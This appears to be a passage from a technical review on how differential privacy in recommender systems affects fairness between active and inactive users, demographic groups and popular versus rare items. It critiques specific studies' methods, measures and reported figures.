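Separate clipping helps when the two gradients differ in size. Suppose an example produces a gradient of length 3 for the user and 0.4 for the items. Clipping them together to a combined length of 1 shrinks both to about a third, which leaves 0.13 for the items. With separate limits of 1, the item gradient stays at 0.4. One example still affects both parts, so the privacy calculation has to count both.

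The last step is an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose decisions are whole numbers, here 1 to keep an item or 0 to drop it. Home & Living has 6,538 users with 20 candidates each, so there are 130,760 decisions. Without the cap, the solver would keep each user's ten highest-scoring items. With the cap, it has to drop some of those items, and all users' lists must be solved together because the gap depends on all of them.

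For BPR-MF on Home & Living at ε = 1, DP-Fair had these effects on NDCG.

| | No privacy | DP-SGD | DP-Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 15.17 | 14.44 | 13.55 |
| Inactive users | 10.73 | 9.15 | 9.87 |
| Gap | 4.44 | 5.29 | 3.68 |
| All users | 11.57 | 10.21 | 10.61 |

Re-ranking cut the accuracy gap between active and inactive users by 30%, making it smaller than it had been without differential privacy. Across the four datasets and two models at ε = 1, the reduction ranged from 23% to 38%. Overall accuracy rose in every case because inactive users make up 80% of all users.

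Yang and colleagues attribute the higher overall accuracy to the way they clip gradients and add noise. But DP-Fair also raised accuracy with privacy turned off, when it only re-ranks, and in all eight comparisons the percentage gain was larger without privacy than at ε = 1. Re-ranking could therefore account for the whole improvement. They did not test separate clipping without re-ranking, which would show whether clipping contributes.

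### The loss to active users

More than half of the reduction in the Home & Living gap came from lowering active users' accuracy. Their NDCG fell by 0.89 points, while inactive users' rose by 0.72. After re-ranking, active users had lost 11% of their accuracy compared with the model without privacy, and inactive users 8%. Re-ranking lowered active users' accuracy in every comparison, and tighter caps lowered it more.

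Some loss for active users may be reasonable, because they still got better recommendations than everyone else and their small loss helped four times as many people. But active users also supply much of the data the recommendations depend on, and a shop may not want to disappoint its most frequent customers. A smaller gap is easier to defend when it comes from improving recommendations for less active users.

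The measure inside the cap makes the loss harder to justify. DP-Fair caps the gap in F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of recommended items that the user actually chose. For a list of ten items, *h* of which are among the user's *m* hidden items,

F1 = 2h / (10 + m).

A user with one hidden item can get an F1 score of at most 2/11, or 18%, even if the list contains that item. A user with five hidden items can score up to 10/15, or 67%. The researchers hid about a tenth of the interactions for testing, which is one or two items for an average Home & Living user and more for an active one. There would therefore be a large F1 gap between active and less active users even if both groups got perfect recommendations, and a strict cap on that gap would force the service to give active users worse lists.

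NDCG doesn't have this problem, because it compares each list with the best possible list for the same user. Yang and colleagues chose F1 because it ignores the order of the items, which makes the integer programme easier to solve.

### Does the privacy guarantee survive re-ranking?

Yang and colleagues say that re-ranking doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee for the model's parameters, because it is post-processing that uses only the recommendation lists. The parameters do stay private, since training has already finished. But users receive the re-ranked lists, and producing those requires information beyond the original lists.

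The solver uses whether each user is active, which depends on their number of interactions, and their F1, which depends on the items they actually chose. Both come from private data, and DP-Fair adds no noise to either, so the post-processing lemma doesn't apply to the final lists.

Suppose the accuracy gap exactly equals the cap. If Ben, an active user, had chosen one more of his recommended items, the gap would exceed the cap, and the solver would have to change somebody's list, perhaps Chloe's. If the solver uses no randomness, Chloe's list is certain to change when Ben's data does, so neither differential privacy nor joint differential privacy holds for any finite ε.

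An attacker would probably find this leak hard to use. Home & Living has about 1,308 active users, so one person's F1 can move the group's average by less than 0.1 percentage points. An operator could hide a change that small by adding very little noise to the two group averages. The integer programme would still be a problem, because it uses each person's own F1 to decide whose items to swap.

### Where the accuracy figures come from

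DP-Fair takes its re-ranking step from Li, Chen and colleagues' *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021). They tested it without differential privacy on three Amazon datasets and counted only the top 5% of users as active. In separate tests, they ranked users by number of purchases, total spending or the price of the most expensive item bought.

For NeuMF on the grocery data, with users ranked by purchases, re-ranking cut the NDCG gap from 32 points to 11. Active users' NDCG fell from 68.3 to 50.0, while everyone else's rose from 36.1 to 39.2. When Li and colleagues ranked users by their most expensive purchase, active users' NDCG fell from 51.5 to 38.8, slightly below that of the other users.

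The method may have had information that a real service lacks. Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues (2022) report in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* that it assumes access to relevance judgments, which identify the recommended items that are right for each user. With these, the solver can move an inactive user's hidden purchase from 14th place into the top ten. A shop doesn't know the user's next purchase when it makes the list, and if it did, it could recommend that item directly.

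Yang and colleagues do not explain how they estimate the F1 scores in their cap. If they used the purchases set aside for testing, DP-Fair's results are too optimistic, and its final lists directly reveal some of those purchases.

Li and colleagues also made the ranking task easier than it would be in a shop, because the model ranked each user's hidden purchases against only 100 random items from a catalogue of thousands. This probably explains much of why NeuMF's overall NDCG on the same grocery data was 38.9 in the earlier study and 11.4 in the later one without privacy. The gap also depends on the test, so a gap of 32 points in one study and 6 in the other doesn't mean that the first recommender was five times as unfair.

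### Repeating the re-ranking experiment

Rahmani and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions, estimating relevance from the training data. They tested six recommendation models on eight datasets, which included films, music, books and places to visit. The gap fell by 42% on average, and overall NDCG rose by 4.4%. Re-ranking can therefore help even when the service has to estimate which items are relevant to users.

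Re-ranking narrowed the gap least on the two shopping datasets, where users had only about 15 interactions each, and most on datasets where users had long histories. This is discouraging for DP-Fair, which its designers tested only on shopping data. Rahmani and colleagues also did not add privacy noise, which would make the scores that guide the re-ranking less reliable.

Whether there was a gap at all depended on how they divided the users. On data from the music service Last.fm, they first compared the top 5% of users by activity with everyone else. NeuMF had an NDCG of 0.039 for the active group and 0.042 for the others, so active users had no advantage. They then compared the 20% of users who had listened to the most popular items with the remaining 80%. With the same recommendations, NDCG was 0.068 for the 20% and 0.035 for the rest.

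Activity and taste are separate traits. Both the niche and the blockbuster users whom Parsarad and Wagner compare can have long histories, so a service that narrows the gap between active and inactive users may leave a larger gap between people with different tastes. In the repeated experiments, re-ranking had no significant effect on popularity lift, which remained high.

Other researchers want to correct the training itself. *Intra- and Inter-Group Optimal Transport for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* traces the gap to unequal treatment of the two groups during training and argues that the usual gap measure is too limited. *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025) describes a training method for reducing unfairness without lowering accuracy, tested on data about films, places and product opinions. In a private recommender, any such method that used people's histories to decide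 whom to help would have to share the privacy budget with ordinary training.

### Removing the least active users

Fang, Du and Wu (2022), in *Differentially private recommender system with variational autoencoders*, also started from the concern that noise might affect users differently depending on how much data they contribute. They used DP-SGD to train a variational autoencoder, which compresses each user's history into a short random vector and then reconstructs the history from it.

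Part of the solution was to remove users and items with too little data. On MovieLens 20M, a set of 20 million film ratings, this reduced the number of users by 30%, from 138,493 to 96,772. It removed only 6% of the ratings, so the removed users were mostly inactive.

After Fang and colleagues removed some users and more than half of the films from the data, the private model's NDCG rose from 0.24 to 0.28. They split each version of the data into its own training and test sets, so the second score leaves out the removed users. If those users had averaged 0.15, removing them would have raised the score to 0.28 without improving anyone's recommendations. Having fewer films also made the ranking task easier. The researchers don't report accuracy for separate groups, so their results can't show whether inactive users gained or lost.

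Fang and colleagues describe their guarantee as user-level, but define it by adding or removing one data sample from a user. It therefore hides only one contribution, though the remaining users average about 193 ratings each. On a smaller MovieLens dataset, NDCG fell from 0.44 to 0.41 with privacy budgets of up to 1, and to 0.28 with budgets of up to 0.3. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that recommenders tend to work better for people who contribute more data, but leave fairness to future work.

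### Federated recommenders

Federated recommenders have the same problem, and it is harder to fix because the server shouldn't know which group each user belongs to. *No prejudice! Fair Federated Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Recommendation* (Agrawal, Sirohi and colleagues, 2023) found accuracy gaps by gender and activity in such a system. Its remedy changes how quickly the model learns from each group. Each device sends noisy information about its user's group and the accuracy of their recommendations, which the server uses to work out which group is getting better recommendations.

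Devices in the better-served group then multiply their updates by 1 − β, and devices in the other group multiply theirs by 1 + β. With β = 0.5, an update of length 1 becomes 0.5 or 1.5. Each device then clips its update and adds Laplace noise for local differential privacy. If the clipping limit is 1, clipping reduces the 1.5 back to 1, so the worse-served group gets no boost. In that case, the method works only by slowing the model's learning from the better-served group.

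Agrawal and colleagues report that their system reduced group unfairness by 47–99% compared with the best earlier methods, while maintaining accuracy. That comparison is between fairness methods, so it doesn't measure how much of the original gap came from privacy noise.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Orthogonal Aggregation for Guaranteeing Gender Fairness in Federated Recommendation*, object to remedies that hold back the better-served group. Their method combines men's and women's updates separately, without revealing to the server which group each user is in.

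1. The man's device multiplies 3 by the vector (2, 1) and sends (6, 3).
2. The woman's device multiplies 4 by (−1, 2), which is at right angles to the first vector, and sends (−4, 8).
3. The server adds the two and returns (2, 11) to both devices.
4. The man's device recovers its group's total as (2 × 2 + 11 × 1) / 5 = 3. The woman's device recovers (2 × −1 + 11 × 2) / 5 = 4.

When there are many users, each device recovers the total for its own group. Random masks hide each message and cancel out when the server adds the messages together. In tests on three datasets, recommendations improved by up to 8.25% for women and 6.36% for men, so the remedy could help one group without harming the other.

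This system uses secure aggregation instead of differential privacy. Adding noise could reduce the benefit, especially for a smaller group, because each group's total covers fewer people than the combined total.

Users who choose privacy can get worse recommendations because of that choice. *Graph Federated Learning for Personalized Privacy Recommendation* (2025) compares users who keep their data private with users who share it, and varies the proportion who share from 10% to 90%. Those who shared generally got better recommendations, although accuracy for private users remained stable.

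### Gender, age and ethnicity

Evidence on demographic groups is scarce, and most of it comes from recommenders without differential privacy. The survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) counts 27 uses of MovieLens in research on fairness to users with sensitive attributes. MovieLens records gender, age and occupation but not race, so researchers can't use it to test whether a recommender serves some racial groups worse than others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured a large loss of accuracy for darker-skinned people, but they measured it in an image classifier, and it can't be converted into a loss of NDCG.

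Even without differential privacy, the group that gets worse recommendations varies between datasets. Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, tried to reproduce 15 published methods for reducing unfairness and succeeded with eight. When they tested recommended lists, the larger gender group usually got better recommendations on MovieLens 1M, while the smaller one did on a Last.fm dataset. Ding and colleagues also found that a basic federated recommender served men better on MovieLens 1M, and that men's and women's favourite items differed by up to nearly 50%.

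One of the methods that Boratto and colleagues reproduced was the re-ranking step that DP-Fair later adopted. They applied it to gender and age groups with four models:

| Data and groups | NDCG gaps before | NDCG gaps after |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, gender | 0.013 to 0.020 | 0.009 to 0.015 |
| MovieLens, age | 0.005 to 0.027 | 0.006 to 0.021 |
| Last.fm, gender | 0.024 to 0.076 | 0.018 to 0.049 |
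| Last.fm, age | 0.030 to 0.044 | 0.034 to 0.060 |

Gender gaps narrowed for every model on both datasets, with almost no change in overall accuracy, but age gaps on Last.fm widened for every model. The Last.fm dataset has only 268 users, and a cap that holds for the data used in re-ranking may not hold for new data, especially in small groups.

These experiments don't show how privacy noise would affect the gaps. If women on a film site have shorter histories than men, the results for inactive users suggest that private training would reduce accuracy more for women. If the two groups have equally long histories but different tastes, the effect could depend more on how many people share each taste. Testing this would require training the same recommender with and without noise and comparing the accuracy for each group. A service that used re-ranking to fix a gap would also need to protect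 users' demographic data, which can be as private as their viewing histories.

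## Does privacy noise favour popular items or unpopular ones?

Experiments have found both effects. In one study, adding noise to users' histories shifted recommendations toward popular items, especially for people who like unpopular ones. In another, adding heavy noise during training made the recommended items less popular than those in users' own histories. A likely explanation is that moderate noise hides individual tastes but not popularity, so the recommender relies on popularity instead. Heavier noise would hide popularity too, making the lists almost random. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and differences in method could explain part of the disagreement.

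### Noisy histories and more popular lists

Müllner and colleagues applied randomised response, which randomly flips yes-or-no answers, to the training data of three recommenders. ENMF is a neural form of matrix factorisation, LightGCN passes information along the links between users and items, and MultVAE is a variational autoencoder. The data were film ratings from MovieLens, listening records from Last.fm and grocery reviews from Amazon. The table shows the smallest change among the three models at ε = 0.1.

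| Dataset | Recall falls by at least | Popularity of recommended items rises by at least | Popularity lift rises by at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 37% | 20% | 36% |
| Last.fm | 48% | 47% | 28% |
| Amazon groceries | 57% | 133% | 128% |

On the Amazon data, accuracy was already lower at ε = 5, where randomised response flips fewer than 1% of answers. The researchers suspect this is because Amazon users had short histories, with 22 interactions on average, compared with 95 on MovieLens and 116 on Last.fm. On MovieLens, however, ENMF and MultVAE became slightly more accurate at large ε, perhaps because a little noise kept them from fitting the training data too closely.

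Nearly everyone's recommendations changed. At ε = 0.1, the average ten-item list kept about three of its original items at best, and fewer than one at worst. Even at ε = 5, MovieLens lists lost three or four items out of ten. Privacy noise may not have caused all of those changes, because retraining a model from a different random start also changes its lists. Müllner and colleagues don't report how much two runs without noise would differ.

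They also compared the 20% of users whose histories had the smallest share of popular items with the 20% whose histories had the largest. The next table gives each group's popularity lift without privacy and at ε = 1.

| Data and model | Users who prefer unpopular items | Users who prefer popular items |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, ENMF | 1.09 → 1.37 | 0.48 → 0.56 |
| MovieLens, LightGCN | 0.42 → 1.16 | 0.53 → 0.73 |
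| MovieLens, MultVAE | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.49 → 0.62 |
| Amazon, ENMF | 1.41 → 1.57 | 0.08 → 0.15 |
| Amazon, LightGCN | 1.83 → 3.10 | 0.71 → 1.27 |
| Amazon, MultVAE | 1.39 → 6.04 | 0.23 → 2.03 |

In all six rows, lift rose more for users who prefer unpopular items than for the other group. Müllner and colleagues call this a "poor get poorer" effect, because these users usually had the higher lift without privacy. LightGCN on MovieLens was an exception, where they had the lower lift.

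MultVAE on Last.fm was a stronger exception. As ε fell from 5 to 2, lift fell from 0.72 to 0.19 for users who prefer unpopular artists and rose from 0.89 to 1.05 for users who prefer popular ones. MultVAE can recommend many obscure items on some datasets, but the researchers found no clear pattern to explain when it does.

Part of the difference between the groups comes from how lift is defined. Suppose noise raises the average popularity of everyone's recommendations by 5 percentage points. If the items in one user's history have an average popularity of 5%, her lift rises by 1, while a user whose history averages 20% has a rise of only 0.25. The same change in the lists therefore widens the gap in lift. The effect is still real, because five extra points are a bigger departure from the first user's taste, but the larger rise in lift doesn't show that noise changed her list more.

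### Training noise and less popular lists

Parsarad and Wagner trained four models on MovieLens and Yelp, using either DP-SGD or randomised response. SVD and BPR are forms of matrix factorisation, NCF combines matrix factorisation with a neural network, and VAE is a variational autoencoder.

With DP-SGD, popularity lift generally fell as privacy became stronger and tended to drop below zero at the smallest values of ε. With randomised response, lift stayed positive and close to its level without privacy. Accuracy also changed much less with ε under randomised response than under DP-SGD.

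NCF was the least sensitive to training noise. At ε near 1, it lost less than 10% of its NDCG with DP-SGD, and on MovieLens it still scored about 0.6 at ε near 0.1. SVD and BPR lost more, and VAE was the most sensitive. This ranking may not hold elsewhere. *Privacy Preserving Recommender Systems Balancing Personalization with Privacy* (2026), a small project on synthetic shopping data, found that NCF lost accuracy much faster than matrix factorisation.

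NCF may have stayed accurate by recommending popular items. DP-SGD greatly reduced the share of the catalogue that NCF recommended, and at weaker privacy levels NCF's popularity lift was higher than without privacy. On Yelp, the mix of business types it recommended also differed greatly from the mix in users' histories, especially for niche users. Parsarad and Wagner think this is because NCF gets a high NDCG by heavily favouring popular items.

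The three user groups had quite different results.

| User group | NDCG | Popularity lift |
|---|---|---|
| Niche | Lowest for every model and dataset. With NCF and DP-SGD, about 0.4 on MovieLens and 0.3 on Yelp. Close to zero with VAE. | Highest in most tests. Above 2.5 with NCF and SVD when DP-SGD noise was weak. |
| Diverse | Highest with NCF, at about 0.7 with DP-SGD and 0.6 with randomised response. | Less affected than the other groups. |
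| Blockbuster | Highest with BPR and SVD, usually above 0.4. | Moderate in most tests, but exceptionally high with VAE and randomised response. |

Parsarad and Wagner conclude that blockbuster users had the highest NDCG across models. That is hard to reconcile with their NCF results, in which diverse users, whose tastes fall between niche and blockbuster, reached 0.7. Blockbuster users scored a little over 0.4 with their best models, BPR and SVD. The finding about niche users is clearer, because they had the lowest scores throughout.

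Accuracy for unpopular items was low at every privacy level and barely changed with ε. Nearly all the accuracy gained from weaker privacy came from popular items. Noise had little effect on accuracy for unpopular items because the models were already so bad at recommending them that there was little accuracy to lose.

### How false interactions bury a rare film

Müllner and colleagues' experiment on MovieLens shows how randomised response can favour popular items. The training data held 60% of the 575,281 positive interactions, about 345,000, plus one sampled blank for each. At ε = 1, each sampled blank has a 26.9% chance of becoming a false positive, which produces about 93,000 false interactions, or an average of about 26 for each of the 3,533 films.

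| | Film with 10 real interactions | Film with 1,000 real interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Real interactions that remain | 7 | 731 |
| False interactions added | 26 | 22 |
| Share of the total that is false | 78% | 3% |

(The popular film gains slightly fewer false interactions because fewer users have a blank for it.)

The noise makes the rare film look more popular than it is. The popular film had 100 times as many interactions before the noise, but only about 22 times as many afterwards. Yet this flatter data could lead the system to recommend popular items more often.

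This is probably because a personal recommendation depends on who likes a film as well as on how many people do. Of the 33 people who now seem to like the rare film, 26 are there by chance and have nothing in particular in common. The model can't learn what kind of person enjoys the film, so it is unlikely to recommend it to anyone. The popular film still has a reliable audience, so even if the model learns nothing about individual tastes, it can recommend the film to everyone because many people liked it. Müllner and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that unpopular items are already hard to recommend and noise makes them harder.

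The sampling shortcut may also have favoured the popular films. As ε approaches zero, randomised response becomes a coin toss, so its output should reveal nothing about the original data. With the shortcut, the popular film would still have about 540 interactions and the rare one about 54, because the shortcut samples only a limited number of blanks, so the difference in popularity would remain visible.

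If every blank were randomised at ε = 0.1, the rare film would have about 2,870 positive reports and the popular one about 2,920. Each count would typically vary by about 39 through chance, so the rare film would have the higher count nearly one time in five. Since there are thousands of rare films, many of them would overtake popular ones. A full version of randomised response might therefore shift recommendations towards less popular films at very small ε, unlike the version that Müllner and colleagues tested.

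### How heavier noise leads to random lists

Parsarad and Wagner attribute the extra exposure for unpopular items to DP-SGD noise strong enough to stop the model from distinguishing them from popular ones.

A simplified example shows how the amount of noise can change the result. A catalogue has 3,258 films, the number in the MovieLens data. The most popular 20% should score 1 for every user, and the rest should score 0. The system adds Gaussian noise to each score and recommends the ten films with the highest noisy scores.

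| Standard deviation of the noise | Popular films on a list of ten |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 |
| 1 | About 8 |
| 5 | About 3 |
| Very large | 2 |

With very large noise in the final scores, the recommendation list is a random sample of the catalogue, so about 20% of its items are popular, the same share as in the catalogue. Real training noise affects the model's vectors instead of the final scores, but it can hide popularity in the same way once it outweighs what the model has learned.

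Differences in taste are usually harder to detect than differences in popularity, because a model can learn that a film is popular from all of its viewers together but must learn which people like it from smaller patterns among them. As noise increases, we would therefore expect the model to lose information about taste before information about popularity. Popularity lift would rise at first, as recommendations became less personal, and then fall below zero as they became random.

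Some of Parsarad and Wagner's results fit this pattern. With DP-SGD, NCF had higher lift than the non-private model at weak privacy levels and tended to have negative lift at strong ones. Müllner and colleagues saw only the rise, perhaps because their shortcut kept popularity visible. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to run both methods on the same models, randomise every blank, and cover a wide range of ε.

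### Why random lists can look fair

Suppose a film service recommends ten random films to each user, and has as many users and films as the MovieLens data that Müllner and colleagues used (6,038 users and 3,533 films). These lists would be almost useless, but they would score well on several fairness measures.

| Measure | Score for random lists | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | About 0.3% for every group | No user gap |
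| Appearances per film | About 17 | Equal exposure |
| Popularity lift | −0.79 | No bias towards popular films |

In the published results, an average of 2.7% of users liked each film in the catalogue, while 12.7% liked each film in a typical user's history. A random list would therefore have a popularity lift of (2.7 − 12.7) / 12.7 = −0.79. The three models had lifts of 0.54 to 0.71 without privacy and higher lifts with strong privacy, so the noise moved them further from random choice.

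A negative lift doesn't show that a recommender is fair to users. Someone whose history contains mostly well-known films would get mostly films that few people like, which is as poor a match as recommending blockbusters to a fan of obscure films. A lift that falls from 0.6 to zero is ambiguous, because the recommender may be matching people's tastes better or may be halfway to choosing at random. Accuracy can help to distinguish the two cases.

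Parsarad and Wagner's measure of fairness to items, which compares the coverage of popular and unpopular items, needs similar care. Random lists would score close to zero by their formula. But they say that their coverage results for unpopular items are the exact reverse of those for popular ones. That would be true if they had measured the fractions of recommended items that are popular and unpopular, since those two fractions must add to 1.

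If so, random lists would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which would explain why the measure turned negative on MovieLens under strong DP-SGD noise. A score of zero would not indicate equal treatment of every item, because a recommender would have to give half of the places to the most popular fifth of the catalogue to reach it.

Parsarad and Wagner recognise that this apparent gain in fairness results indirectly from lower accuracy, but they still recommend DP-SGD for systems that need both high accuracy and fairness. Their results support that advice only at moderate privacy levels, because the negative scores on MovieLens came with low accuracy. A useful check would be to report the private model's scores next to those of two simple recommenders, one that chooses items at random and one that gives everyone the most popular items.

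### Why the studies disagree about randomised response

The difference between DP-SGD and randomised response can't explain the whole conflict, because both studies applied randomised response to MovieLens and still got different results. Müllner and colleagues saw large changes in accuracy and popularity, while Parsarad and Wagner saw small ones. Their experiments differed in several other ways.

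| | Müllner and colleagues | Parsarad and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Models | ENMF, LightGCN, MultVAE | NCF, BPR, SVD, VAE |
| MovieLens ratings used as positives | 4 and 5 stars | Ratings below 3 removed |
| Share of data used for training | 60% | 80% |
| Choice of model settings | Tuned without privacy | Tuned for each privacy method |
| Training runs per result | 5 | 2 to 6 |
| Accuracy measure | Recall for ten items | NDCG for ten items |

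The treatment of blanks could matter most. If Parsarad and Wagner's program perturbed only positive feedback, as they write, it deleted interactions without adding false ones. At ε = 0.1, a film with 10 interactions would keep about 5 and a film with 1,000 would keep about 525. The popular film would still have about 100 times as many, and all the rare film's remaining interactions would be real. Popularity lift would stay nearly the same, and accuracy would fall less than it would with false interactions, as they found. Their code is public, so other researchers could check whether it left blanks unchanged.

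Tuning could widen the difference. Müllner and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen on the original data, which may have made their models fit false interactions too closely. Parsarad and Wagner retuned each model for each privacy method, choosing the settings with the best NDCG. That may favour settings that produce popular recommendations, since popular items accounted for most of the NDCG.

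Small differences in Parsarad and Wagner's results are weak evidence because they come from few runs. They ran NCF six times for each setting, but SVD, BPR and VAE only twice each on Yelp. They estimate that training took about 64,000 hours on a graphics processor, so more runs would have been expensive. Two runs are enough to notice a collapse in accuracy, but not to tell whether two nearby values of ε lead to different accuracy.

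Müllner and colleagues' accuracy measure may exaggerate the losses. It averages each user's percentage change in Recall, which means dividing by zero for users who had no correct recommendations before the noise was added. If the researchers left those users out, the average excludes everyone who went from no correct recommendations to one or more. It would still include users who had a correct recommendation by chance and lost it when the model was retrained, so the average could fall even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

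Parsarad and Wagner may instead have made their test too easy. They don't state how many items each model had to rank, but mention that recommenders often rank a user's own items against a random sample. An NDCG of 0.6 or 0.7 would be high if the models had ranked all 3,258 films. If a hidden film is more popular than 95% of the catalogue, only about five of 99 random films would be more popular, so sorting by popularity alone would rank it about sixth. In the full catalogue, about 163 films would rank ahead of it. A model like NCF would therefore score well on a sampled test even if noise had obscured everything except popularity.

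Two other studies also disagree. Ferrara, Mancino and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Differentially Private Data on Recommendation*, applied randomised response to every cell of the table, including the blanks. They took 1,800 samples from three datasets and trained four recommenders on each sample, without privacy and at ε = 3, 2 and 0.5. They report that a smaller ε was always associated with lower accuracy and more popularity bias. Popularity bias tended to increase more in samples with a higher average number of ratings per item, and less in those with a higher average number per user.

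These results seem to support Müllner and colleagues without relying on their shortcut. But one of the four recommenders gives everyone the most popular items. Noise can hardly make those lists more popular, yet Ferrara and colleagues report the same trend for that recommender. They may have counted popularity in the noisy data, where false interactions make every item look more popular, especially at small ε. If so, part of the increase would come from the counting and not from the recommendations. They also report how the change in popularity varies with ε, but not how large it is on average.

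In *Robustness of privacy-preserving collaborative recommenders against popularity bias problem*, Gulsoy and colleagues (2023) found that users with more privacy got less popular and more diverse recommendations across ten algorithms and three datasets. In their experiments, users chose how much to disguise their data, and the system added random noise to their ratings and fake ratings for items they hadn't rated. Recommendations became less accurate, but the researchers consider the loss tolerable.

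This method doesn't provide a formal ε, so its noise level can't be compared directly with those in the other studies. Fake ratings could put fewer popular items in lists by flattening the differences between items, as they would if randomised response covered every blank. Gulsoy and colleagues also tried three methods for reducing popularity bias and found that they worked much less well as privacy increased. These methods usually move popular items down the list, so they may be less effective when fake ratings make it hard to tell which items are popular.

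### Different measures can give different answers

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, point out that researchers use "popularity bias" to mean at least three things: that recommended items are popular, that a few items take most of the exposure, or that recommendations are more popular than the user's own history. A recommender that gave everyone the same ten obscure films would be strongly biased by the second definition but not by the first.

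Popularity lift compares the average popularity of the items in a list with the average in the user's history. Suppose half the films in Ana's history have been watched by 50% of users and the other half by 10%, so the average is 30%. A list of ten films that each have a popularity of 30% would give her a lift of zero, although none of them is as popular as the hits she watches or as obscure as the other films. One very popular film can also change the average, and therefore the lift, of a short list considerably.

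Schirmer and colleagues propose comparing the whole spread of popularity in a user's recommendations with that in her history. Their method finds the median popularity of her recommendations and checks whether about half of her history is less popular than that. It repeats the check at other points in the distribution and averages the squared differences. This would detect the problem with Ana's list, and it could show whether privacy noise makes lists more uniform even when their average popularity stays the same.

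Measures can also conflict within a single experiment. Parsarad and Wagner report novelty, which is higher when recommended items are less popular. On MovieLens, stronger privacy lowered popularity lift and generally increased novelty, as expected. On Yelp, it lowered both, which seems contradictory.

The explanation may be that novelty averages the logarithms of popularity. Three businesses with popularities of 1%, 1% and 40% have an average popularity of 14% and a novelty of 3.4. Three businesses at 10% each have a lower average, 10%, but also a lower novelty, 2.3, because the logarithm gives a lot of weight to the two obscure businesses in the first group. Noise that replaced the most obscure items and the biggest hits with moderately popular ones would therefore lower both measures.

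### Offline tests reward popular items

All the privacy experiments above are offline tests, which measure whether a system can predict withheld parts of users' histories. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) calls this the dominant approach in recommender research. Offline testing is fast and cheap, but *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) presents it as a first stage that can rule out weaker models before tests with real users.

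Offline tests favour popular items because they usually give no credit for a good suggestion that the user has never come across.

Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, tried to reduce this bias by using a language model to judge recommended items that users hadn't rated. The model based its judgements on a summary of each user's tastes, which it had first written from their history. Otero and Parapar used these judgements to rank 31 versions of recommendation algorithms by accuracy, and compared this ranking with one based on how popular each version's recommendations were.

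On MovieLens, filling in the blanks weakened the link between accuracy and popularity. With the most effective instructions, Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, fell by about 0.2, so the two rankings disagreed on an extra 10% of pairs. On a dataset of only well-known books, the same method usually strengthened the link between NDCG and popularity, by up to 0.18, because nearly every new positive judgement went to a popular book. The language model may also be biased towards famous films. When it was given only a list of the user's ratings, without the written summary, the link on MovieLens became slightly stronger by one accuracy measure.

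Real users' answers are better evidence but harder to collect. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) compared ordinary offline tests with two datasets that have far fewer missing responses. In one, 51 active MovieLens users said how much they wanted to watch films that several algorithms had recommended. The other, KuaiRec, comes from a video app and records how 1,411 people responded to almost all of 3,327 short videos.

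On MovieLens, the best offline test had a τ of 0.43 with users' answers, so it ordered about 72% of pairs of models correctly. For ten-item lists of films that users were very interested in, the best τ was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. The model that ranked first by users' answers ranked 40th in the offline test that matched those answers most closely.

On KuaiRec, τ was negative for every test design and as low as −0.59, so some offline tests came close to reversing the order of the models. Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Some models treated the share of a video watched as a star rating, which may have put them at a disadvantage, and with this data the researchers could not train on earlier views and test on later ones. The MovieLens agreement might also be too high, because the films that users judged came from recommendation lists, which tend to contain popular items.

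Neither of these studies compared a recommender with a private version of itself, so we can't use them to work out how wrong the privacy results are, but they do suggest the direction of the error. If noise makes a system recommend popular items instead of obscure ones that suit the user, an offline test will probably miss some of the harm. The Recall losses that Müllner and colleagues measured could therefore understate how much worse the recommendations became for people with unusual tastes, and the true loss for NCF could be larger than the small one they found. If noise instead makes lists random, offline tests will detect the loss of accuracy more easily, because random lists contain few popular items.

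Researchers could check this with KuaiRec by training models on its sparser data, with and without privacy noise, and comparing the recommendations with people's responses to nearly every video. They could then see whether the private model no longer recommended obscure videos that people liked, even if those videos were missing from the sparser data.

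## Can the privacy budget be divided so that rare items lose less?

Yes, the budget can be divided this way, but popular items lose some accuracy, though they usually have more than they need. Under user-level privacy, one privacy budget covers all of a user's ratings, and an operator can allocate more of it to her ratings of rare items. In a test on film ratings at ε = 1, this reduced the error for the rarest films by more than a fifth compared with an earlier method that already favoured them. How much accuracy popular items should lose is partly a question of fairness, and different definitions of fairness lead to very different answers.

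### Leaving out rare films, or keeping the rarest ratings

DPALS, the private alternating least squares method, adds the same amount of noise for every film, so the vectors of rare films are mostly noise. As one remedy, Chien and colleagues tried learning vectors only for frequently rated films and predicting the user's own average rating for the rest.

With a smaller privacy budget, the model was most accurate when trained on fewer films. On MovieLens 10M, which has 10,677 films, the most accurate model was trained on 60% of the films at ε = 20, 40% at ε = 5 and 5% at ε = 1. That 5% is about 530 films, but they account for more than half of the ratings. Without privacy, training on all the films worked best.

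At ε = 1, more than 10,000 films therefore get no personalised predictions. Dev gave his three films 2, 5 and 4 stars, so his average is 3.7. If none of the catalogue's silent comedies is among the 530 films, the program predicts 3.7 stars for each one, whether or not he would like it. Once ten popular films score above 3.7, no silent comedy can reach his list. Chien and colleagues left these films out to improve average accuracy, but this was also a choice about fairness to the films and the people who like them.

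Their other remedy concerns the cap on how many ratings each user contributes. Choosing those ratings at random makes popular films even more dominant than in the original data, because people who rate few films tend to rate popular ones. A cap of 50 keeps every rating from a user with 50 ratings but only 5% from a user with 1,000, who is more likely to have rated rare films.

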